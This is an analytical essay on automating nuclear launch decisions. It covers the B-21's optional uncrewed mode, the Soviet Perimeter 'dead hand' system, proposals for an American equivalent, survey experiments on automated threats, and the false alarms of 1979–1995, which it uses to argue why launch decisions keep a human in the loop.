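The B-21 Raider, the new American stealth bomber, is the clearest example of a nuclear bomber with an uncrewed option. The U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet describes it as nuclear capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". The idea dates from the start of the programme. The War Zone's *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable* took a heavily redacted Pentagon audit from 2015 as evidence that engineers were designing the aircraft around an uncrewed capability. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) reads the same audit more cautiously, as showing at least a wish for that capability or for a way to add it quickly.

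The generals responsible for the bombers have shown little enthusiasm for flying them without crews. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who led Air Force Global Strike Command in the early 2010s, had seen no good argument that leaving out the crew offered a significant advantage in global strike missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nary a Binary Issue*. A 2013 Air Force planning document for drones, quoted by Horowitz and colleagues, warned that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that the service might not consider it even then.

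General Robin Rand, Kowalski's second successor, was more direct in 2016. *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016) reports that he wanted people in the cockpit, "particularly as we do the dual-capable mission with the nuclear weapons". On the same occasion, Randall Walden, who ran the B-21 programme, treated uncrewed flight as a basic requirement whose timing was still to be decided.

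Rand's remark expressed a preference, not a rule. It may partly reflect what Horowitz and colleagues call a trust gap, in which people reject a machine even where it performs better. They cite a survey of soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. The soldiers preferred crewed aircraft because they believed a pilot with "skin in the game" would do better, although there was no evidence for this. Other military personnel dispute the finding. With nuclear weapons, there are also reasons for a crew that do not depend on who flies better, such as keeping custody of the weapon and being able to question an order.

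Cost gives the Air Force little reason to remove the crew from its bombers. The Air Force dropped a plan to pair the B-21 with an uncrewed combat aircraft of similar size, and Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, explained that removing the crew does not save much on a large aircraft, according to Flying's *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone*. A B-21 costs about $692 million in 2022 prices, roughly 30 times as much as the MQ-9 that came down in the Middle East, so the Air Force would be reluctant to risk losing one by flying it without a pilot.

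In January 2026 General Stephen Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, called the uncrewed option for the B-21 "a future capability" in The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General* and said that the command was planning for crewed flight. There was a separate debate about who should crew it. Davis's predecessor, General Thomas Bussiere, had recommended one pilot and one weapons officer, and The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* took this as a sign that the aircraft could do much of the flying itself.

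On 9 July 2026 the Air Force chose a crew of two pilots for the B-21. Its statement, *Air Force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, refers only to the aircraft's "mission profile", and Stars and Stripes (2026) noted that the service released no criteria for the decision. Both plans put two people aboard, so the choice between them had little to do with custody of nuclear weapons. The statement does not mention nuclear missions or uncrewed flight, and it does not rule out using the uncrewed option later.

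*B-21 Raider to fly with two-pilot configuration* (Stassis, 2026), published that week, suggests a bigger role for uncrewed aircraft, with the planned fleet of 100 or more coming "in variants with and without pilots". This is probably a loose description of the option in the Air Force's fact sheet, which describes a single aircraft that could fly either way. Davis's answer in January does not suggest a separate pilotless model either. The first operational B-21 is due at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027, with two pilots.

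Even if the Air Force flew the B-21 without a crew only on conventional missions, an adversary who detected one could not tell whether it carried nuclear bombs or had anyone in the cockpit. A promise that nuclear flights would always have a crew might reassure Americans about custody of the weapons, but it would not help a foreign radar operator tell which kind of flight he was detecting.

There is less public evidence of Russian interest. Horowitz and colleagues mention a lieutenant general in the Russian Air Force who said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. His remark is weak evidence of a programme because the date was three decades away.

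### Whether fear leads states to accept riskier machines

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state's willingness to take such risks generally depends on how sure it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state gains little from extra speed or endurance, so it has no reason to accept new kinds of accident. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike has more to gain, and may accept a machine that a more secure state would reject. It would be more likely to automate its warning systems, put nuclear weapons on long-endurance uncrewed platforms, let weapons select targets or move towards automated launch. The researchers describe this as a tendency and do not expect any state to do all of these things together.

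A government that feared its missile submarines would soon be exposed might raise alert levels or give more people authority to launch, even if the fear were unjustified. Some analysts think that AI and swarms of sea drones will soon make these submarines detectable. Horowitz and colleagues doubt it, because an attacker would have to detect, identify and track each submarine, possibly for days, until a weapon arrived, and would have to do this to the whole fleet at nearly the same time.

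Events since 2019 partly fit the argument. Russia, which worries about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, tested Poseidon and the Burevestnik cruise missile in 2025, but this is weak confirmation because Poseidon was already one of the paper's examples. North Korea's Haeil drone is a better test of the argument because it appeared in 2023 and belongs to a state with a small arsenal and powerful enemies. The United States has a large and well-hidden submarine force and, as one would expect from the argument, has kept crews on its new bomber.

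China fits this explanation less well. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials feared their warning systems would miss a surprise attack, and that the country was investing in AI to help detect one. But China's most visible response has been to build more than 300 new missile silos, which satellite images revealed in 2021. A rich state can afford to protect itself with more missiles, so fear alone may not be enough to make it choose risky autonomy. A government's fear is also hard to measure from outside, and analysts who infer it from the strange weapons a state builds would be reasoning in a circle if they then used it to explain those weapons.

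The evidence is weakest for platforms on patrol. Russia and North Korea have demonstrated one-way vehicles, but neither has shown an uncrewed bomber or missile submarine carrying nuclear weapons in peacetime. Poseidon needs autonomy largely because radio hardly works underwater, regardless of how much risk Russia is willing to take. Even a nervous government might have good reason not to send nuclear weapons on uncrewed patrols, since an enemy could steal a weapon with no guard aboard. A Poseidon left on the seabed to wait for a signal would be the first clear case of such a patrol.

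## Systems that would launch automatically

A nuclear weapon on patrol needs a signal before it attacks, and an enemy might kill the only leader who can send it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand", to order retaliation in that case. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch. Perimeter was autonomous only if it could order a launch without that approval, since otherwise it passed the decision to a surviving officer.

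### How Perimeter would work

Most public knowledge of Perimeter dates from the early 1990s, when Russian officers and engineers began to talk about it. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, relied on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, also describes the system, but it draws partly on Blair's later research, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

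The supreme commander, the president in today's Russia, has to authorise this kind of retaliation in advance. He would probably do so early in a conflict, when he would also issue a "preliminary command" that connects the links through which a launch order would travel. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest military body, then sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from firing missiles, and it allows the station to order a launch without another message from the General Staff.

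The equipment then checks whether it still has contact with the leadership and whether nuclear explosions have occurred on national territory. Accounts of the sensors differ, but they mention ground shocks, light, radiation and blast pressure. As long as the leaders are in contact, the decision stays with them. If contact fails but the sensors detect no explosion, nothing should happen, since a broken cable can also cut contact.

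If contact is lost and the sensors detect explosions, authority passes to the people on duty. Warrior Maven quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, as saying that duty officers would go to deep bunkers shaped like concrete globes and could launch the command rockets once all the conditions held.

A command rocket carries a radio transmitter over the missile fields and would broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to Podvig's book. Missiles in silos could launch without any action by their own crews, even if every other communication link to them had been destroyed. Blair wrote that missiles on trucks would fire in the same way. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

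On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair identified the first as a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the rockets could relay an order, but weaker evidence for an automatic trigger, because the General Staff had started the process and there were no nuclear explosions to detect.

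### Whether a person remained in the chain

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains interviews with two insiders who contradicted each other. One was Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run Russia's land-based missiles. In December 1992 he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system and that nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that it was switched off and that Russia would activate it only in a crisis.

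The other insider was Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile institute. Hines and colleagues record him saying in September 1993 that his team had designed the sensors and the automatic trigger, and that his director and a senior party official had approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

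If Surikov was right, Korobushin told an American that a mechanism existed even though he had helped to stop it. He might have wanted the United States to believe in it. Or he may have been thinking of the command rockets, which did exist, and the difference may have been lost in the interview. Both records are summaries based on notes, so the exact words are uncertain.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports Surikov. Under the original plan, the leadership could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a certain time. Planners abandoned this plan because they might have been unable to stop the countdown. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed the automatic version, and that a person at a command centre must order the launch. Blair's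 account falls between the two. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic, which leaves it unclear whether the team was free to refuse.

The evidence therefore suggests that the system kept a human in the loop. By the time the duty officers had to act, their leader would already have given permission, the sensors would have reported explosions, and the officers would have been unable to reach anyone. They could still have refused to launch, but they would have had few ways to check whether the equipment was wrong.

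There is less support for the popular image of a computer that is always ready to fire. Even Korobushin and Blair, who describe the most automated versions, say that people have to switch the system on first. The popular image appears in The Moscow Times (2020), which mentioned reports of a system that would "automatically trigger" missile launches after a nuclear attack.

Perimeter's current condition is uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, said in an interview in the late 2010s that it was functioning and had been improved. Warrior Maven comments that it is unclear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved". Some version probably still exists, but no reliable public evidence shows whether Russia has added newer software or changed the role of the duty officers.

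### The deterrence logic

An attacker gains a great deal by killing a rival's leaders if nobody else can order retaliation. Suppose a government believes that a strike on the enemy's capital would cut the chance of retaliation from 95 per cent to 40 per cent. In a desperate crisis, it might attack. If a surviving system would launch the missiles anyway, the chance would stay near 95 per cent, and the attacker would only have killed the people who could have agreed to a ceasefire. The Soviet Union had particular reason to worry about such a strike because its launch decisions were highly centralised.

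Perimeter could also have made a hasty launch less likely. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first explosion. A leader who expected to die in the attack, with no retaliation to follow, would have a strong reason to fire at once. If he trusted Perimeter to retaliate, he could wait and find out whether the warning was a false alarm.

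The United States had the same problem and, according to Blair, relied more on people. He wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such delegation also protects against the loss of leadership, but it means more people can start a nuclear war.

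### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) based their case for automation on shrinking warning times. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a RAND Corporation engineer quoted in the paper thought a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning.

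Lowther and McGiffin considered other solutions to the shrinking time for decisions. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate, but that would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps losing the country's leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also station missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and became more willing to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on the remaining option, the AI system with predetermined responses. They mainly wanted the government to admit that it would have less time to decide.

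Five years later they set out a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after taking office, a president would go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary it had been switched on.

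They present this as a way to use AI without giving it authority to decide, which is only partly true of automatic mode. The president would have chosen the responses in advance, but the machine would decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. A real attack might not closely resemble any of the scenarios.

The American design would also act earlier than Perimeter. In automatic mode, it could respond to weapons still on their way, when the warning might be false, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. James Winnefeld's proposal for conditional orders is much more cautious, since it would wait hours after several confirmed explosions.

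To reduce the risk of error, Lowther and McGiffin propose that several programs of different design assess the same data, with a person stepping in if they disagree. They compare this to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The arrangement would catch a mistake in one program, but it would help much less if all the programs received the same false data from a broken sensor or a hacker. It could also fail to save time when time was shortest, because a clever attacker would try to make the programs disagree so that a person had to step in.

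Most of the published replies are hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the original plan as giving AI control over the launch button. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote in their second article, found the phrase "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" too vague to debate, though they did not want people simply to call such ideas crazy.

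AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an AI trusted with this decision would have to resist opponents who manipulated its input data, and engineers have found that kind of robustness very hard to achieve. There are also no data from nuclear wars to train it on. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the existing warning system collects plenty of data for narrower tasks, such as recognising a missile's heat. Both points can be true, because recognising a launch is much easier than judging what an enemy intends by it.

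Hacking is also a serious risk. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, cites wargames in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The paper also notes that nearly all scholars, including those optimistic about AI in early warning, oppose removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

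I think the strongest objection is that the United States can already absorb an attack and let a president or a successor retaliate later with surviving submarines. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans that require prompt retaliation. ChinaTalk's 2026 discussion *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. Lowther and McGiffin would answer that submarines are of little use if nobody is alive to send them orders. That risk is a good reason to protect communications and the line of succession, but a much weaker reason to let a machine launch before the first warhead lands.

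### Automation as a commitment device

So far, dead hand systems have been meant to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use one to get its way in a war it had started.

A nuclear-armed country can reasonably doubt that any leader would carry out a threat against it, because doing so would invite nuclear retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

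Leaders have imperfect ways of committing themselves to a nuclear threat. They can make the threat in public so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, put missiles on high alert or let junior officers decide when to fire. In each case a person still has to choose to launch, and may back down. A computer would follow its program even if the result was a disaster for its owner. Somebody still has to build the system and switch it on, and may keep a way to override it, so automation reduces human choice without removing it.

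Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people respond to such a threat. Their respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin only warned NATO vaguely against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In the next, he explicitly threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. Some respondents read that people would control the launch, and others that Russian AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In the scenario, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

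The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first study, they told participants outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They left this out of the later studies, which made the two threats more alike. Members of the public read only one of the explicit threats, chosen at random, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

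| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

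In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. The 2026 article reports an effect on public belief of over 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3 points in the paper's first study.

The MPs' answers are more interesting because MPs are closer to real decisions. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 per cent when people controlled the launch and 39.1 per cent when a computer did. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat, a difference of roughly ten people in a group this size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to explain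 to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit. Among MPs, an explicit threat under human control raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 3.62 points compared with the vague warning, and automation added almost nothing more. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, the explicit threat added 0.39 points and automation another 0.18.

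The random assignment is good evidence that the wording caused the differences in the answers, but the study is much weaker evidence about a real crisis. The MPs risked nothing by answering, had no secret briefings and did not have to consult allies. In reality, the prime minister and other NATO governments would make the decision, probably over several days, and they could negotiate or look for a way to disable the system. The study covers one country and one scenario, and it does not show whether Putin, or any other leader, would be willing to give up control.

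### Why others have to know and believe it

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and does not tell anyone in time. Perimeter, too, was still secret when the Soviet Union tested its command rockets in 1984, and American intelligence saw the flights without recognising their purpose. A secret system can reassure its owner's leaders that they can wait, but it cannot deter an enemy from attacking them.

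Announcing the system is not enough, because a government could be lying. If automated threats work, every government that makes threats has a reason to claim that it has automated them, without taking the risk of doing so. In 1959, 25 years before that test, Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets would fire automatically. Such a claim is also harder to believe because other states know that leaders dislike giving up control.

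A state would find it difficult to prove that its system would launch automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state is likely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even the code would not show whether the leader had kept a secret way to turn the system off, so other states could not verify the commitment the way one driver can see another throw a steering wheel out of the window.

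Other evidence might persuade people that such a system is real. Spies or intercepted messages could confirm it, and a leader who announced it publicly would risk his reputation if the claim turned out to be false. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a ruler who distrusted his own officers or was losing a war. They add that even a moderate chance that the system was real might make the target consider backing down.

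Their experiment did not test this part of the problem, because they told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would probably have to act on a disputed intelligence report, so an automated threat could well have a smaller effect than the one they measured.

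## Why launch decisions get a stricter rule

Armed forces already let some weapons fire without human approval. A warship facing many missiles at once may shoot them down automatically, because its crew could not approve each shot in time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows this by requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, is stricter. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) says this commitment appears to rule out a dead hand.

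### Errors that nobody can take back

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The errors were fatal, but the army could hold its fire and investigate before the next shot. Launch decisions get a stricter rule because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled once it is launched.

A leader who waits can usually still launch later, as long as some weapons survive and someone is alive to order their use. The risk of delay therefore depends on how vulnerable a country's forces are. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would not need to launch missiles on a warning that might be false, whatever software it used.

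A mistaken launch could also do far more damage than a mistake by any other weapon. A faulty Patriot battery can destroy aircraft within its range, but a missile fired by mistake at a nuclear-armed state would be a real attack, and that state's reply could start a general nuclear war. Even an alert that stops short of launch carries some of this risk. After the American false alarms of 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their screens and respond with an alert of their own. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

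### The two demands on nuclear control

The "always/never" requirement is that weapons fire whenever the president orders it and never otherwise. Better equipment can reduce both the risk that weapons fail to fire when ordered and the risk that they fire without an order. With any given equipment, though, reducing one risk tends to increase the other.

Warning satellites compare the heat they detect with the heat of earlier missile launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that the satellites have to be sensitive enough to miss nothing, so they also detect many things that turn out to be harmless.

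The same thing happens when a person and a machine share the launch decision. Suppose, for illustration, that each would fail to respond to 5 per cent of real attacks and would respond to 1 per cent of false alarms, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either could launch alone, 0.25 per cent of real attacks would go unanswered and about 2 per cent of false alarms would end in a launch. If both had to agree, about 10 per cent of real attacks would go unanswered and 0.01 per cent of false alarms would end in a launch.

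Automation can serve either demand, depending on what the machine is allowed to do. A machine that can launch by itself makes retaliation more certain and accidents more likely, while one that can only block a launch reduces both. If Perimeter's duty officers could refuse to launch, the system was closer to a machine that can only block. In practice, the person and the machine would often make related mistakes, because the same false data could mislead both.

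### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system of that period had three levels of response. Duty officers at four command posts first discussed a suspicious detection among themselves. If it still looked dangerous, they held a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last level was a "missile attack conference", which included the president.

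Hart and Goldwater counted 78 first-level discussions of possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, along with about 3,700 routine ones. Four cases went to the second level, although GAO, Congress's auditor, lists five in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). No case had ever gone to the third level.

Two of these alarms came from real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed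 at first to be heading for the United States.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing got into the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and looked like a mass raid. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. Over 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on NORAD's screen, but the radars that should have detected them showed nothing, and neither did the satellites. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some of that sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

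By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Accounts differ on what else happened. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. He had the records at hand, but he also had reason to reassure the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. In a later summary, the National Security Archive says that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Nobody fully explained the fault, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce it.

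The next fault was in a 46-cent computer chip. To check that its lines to the other command posts worked, NORAD constantly sent filler messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The failing chip changed some zeros to twos. On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

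On 3 June the display showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Engineers then installed software to catch the error, but it failed on 6 June, when the false missile counts returned and bomber crews started their engines again.

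NORAD's own screens never showed these missiles because they got their data by another route, and the staff in Colorado could not see what their computer was sending out. NORAD later added a display of the outgoing data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Brown told Carter he also wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause officers to ignore a real one.

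Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. These judgements are compatible, because a false alarm could damage relations even when nobody was about to launch. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the November alarm.

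### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the centre near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. An alarm reported an American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to be in line, which was possible only near the equinox.

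The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and he believed the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50. According to Chatham House, he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer and was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

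Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was an informed guess about American strategy, which could have been wrong. Forden and colleagues also think that the system may have passed the warning to the General Staff automatically, in which case other people could also have stopped it. Soviet policy at the time was probably to launch only once an attack had begun to land, so a different report from Petrov would not necessarily have led to war.

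In 1995 the warning equipment worked, but communication failed. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled an American Trident submarine missile. Norway had sent Russia a notice in December, but the radar operators did not have it. This time a single missile did not reassure Russian officers, because they thought one might explode at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack.

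President Boris Yeltsin announced soon afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of the incident. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rates the danger at about 3 out of 10, because Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions and not to launch over a single missile. The Russian military also insisted that the system had stopped the alarm as intended, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. The official records remain secret, but Podvig's argument about procedure seems better founded than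 the more dramatic accounts.

### How rare false alarms would have to be

False alarms matter so much because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that real nuclear attacks happen once in a thousand years on average, and that false alarms which pass every technical filter happen once in ten years. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Even if the system never missed an attack, 100 of every 101 alarms would be false.

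If a machine launched on every such alarm, and false alarms came independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in *t* years would be 1 − e^(−*rt*). With *r* at 0.1 and *t* at 40, that is 98 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates.

| False alarms a year (illustrative) | Chance that a given alarm is real | Chance of a mistaken launch in 40 years |
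|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.00025 | 80% | 1% |

To keep the risk under 1 per cent, the system would have to produce fewer than one false alarm every 4,000 years (0.00025 a year), and even at that rate one alarm in five would be false.

The starting figure of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic by the standards of 1979 and 1980. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. To get down to 0.1 a year, a further filter would have to stop all but one in 27 of them. Modern systems may do much better.

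A defender of automatic launch could reply that nobody would leave such a system on for 40 years. If a government switched it on only during crises, for a total of one month, the same false alarm rate would give a risk of about 0.8 per cent. A real attack would also be more likely in a crisis, which makes any given alarm more believable. This is a fair answer to the 98 per cent figure, but it assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times. They may be more common, because forces are moving and exercises can look like preparations for war. A mistaken launch would also be most likely to provoke immediate retaliation during a crisis.

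### What testing cannot show

Operating experience cannot make up for the lack of real nuclear wars on which to train and test a machine. A system would have to run for about 12,000 years without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that false alarms happen less than once in 4,000 years. Simulations are much faster, but they include only the faults that somebody thought of.

The historical alarms had different causes: a falling rocket body, misplaced test data, a cheap chip, sunlight on clouds and a lost letter. GAO concluded that false indications of launches could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Engineers can fix each fault afterwards, as the Soviet Union apparently did when it added a satellite with a different viewing angle, but this does little to prepare the system for the next fault.

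Lin argues that an AI which combined all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic test contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack. But that depends on where the false data enter. In 1979 they affected NORAD's processed display, while the direct feeds from satellites and radars showed no attack. Software that compared the two might have detected the mismatch as quickly as the officers did. Lin's argument would hold if a fault or a hacker put consistent false data into every feed. Rejecting the alarm would then require information from outside the system, such as the fact that a test was under way.

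An opponent could also produce false data on purpose. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, warns that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool image-recognition software, and that an enemy could corrupt the data a system learns from. A nuclear-armed enemy has little reason to fake its own attack, since it would suffer the retaliation, and more reason to hide a real one. A third party that wanted two rivals to destroy each other would have a motive to fake an attack, and if the launch system were automatic, it would have to fool only the machine.

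Depp and Scharre ask whether two independent AI systems, trained on different data, could guard against such deception. Lowther and McGiffin propose a similar setup with several programs.

### The decision is political

Even if a machine could recognise an attack with complete certainty, the government would still have to choose whether to retaliate at once, hit only military targets, offer a ceasefire or do nothing. Choosing means weighing the lives of millions of people against aims such as deterring further attacks. No test could show that a machine had chosen correctly, because people disagree about what the correct choice would be.

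Lin thinks launch decisions need wisdom, compassion and mercy, and he leaves open whether computers could ever have these qualities. He also thinks people who do not fear nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make these decisions. A president is also accountable to voters and courts, and can negotiate with an enemy who wants to stop the war.

This is why many specialists treat the launch decision separately from the rest of the nuclear command system. Chris McGuire, a former American official who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, wants AI used throughout that system, especially in early warning, but wants the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When he suggested in 2021 that the government say so publicly, defence officials wondered why anyone would do otherwise.

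Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president choose a response in advance, but such a response could not allow for an enemy leader who was on the telephone asking to stop.

### The case for trusting the machine

People make fatal mistakes too. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Ground controllers had mistaken it for an American spy plane, and they did not change their minds when the fighter pilot reported that it had flashing lights.

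In his memoir, the former defence secretary Robert Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him it was a false alarm. Gates places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

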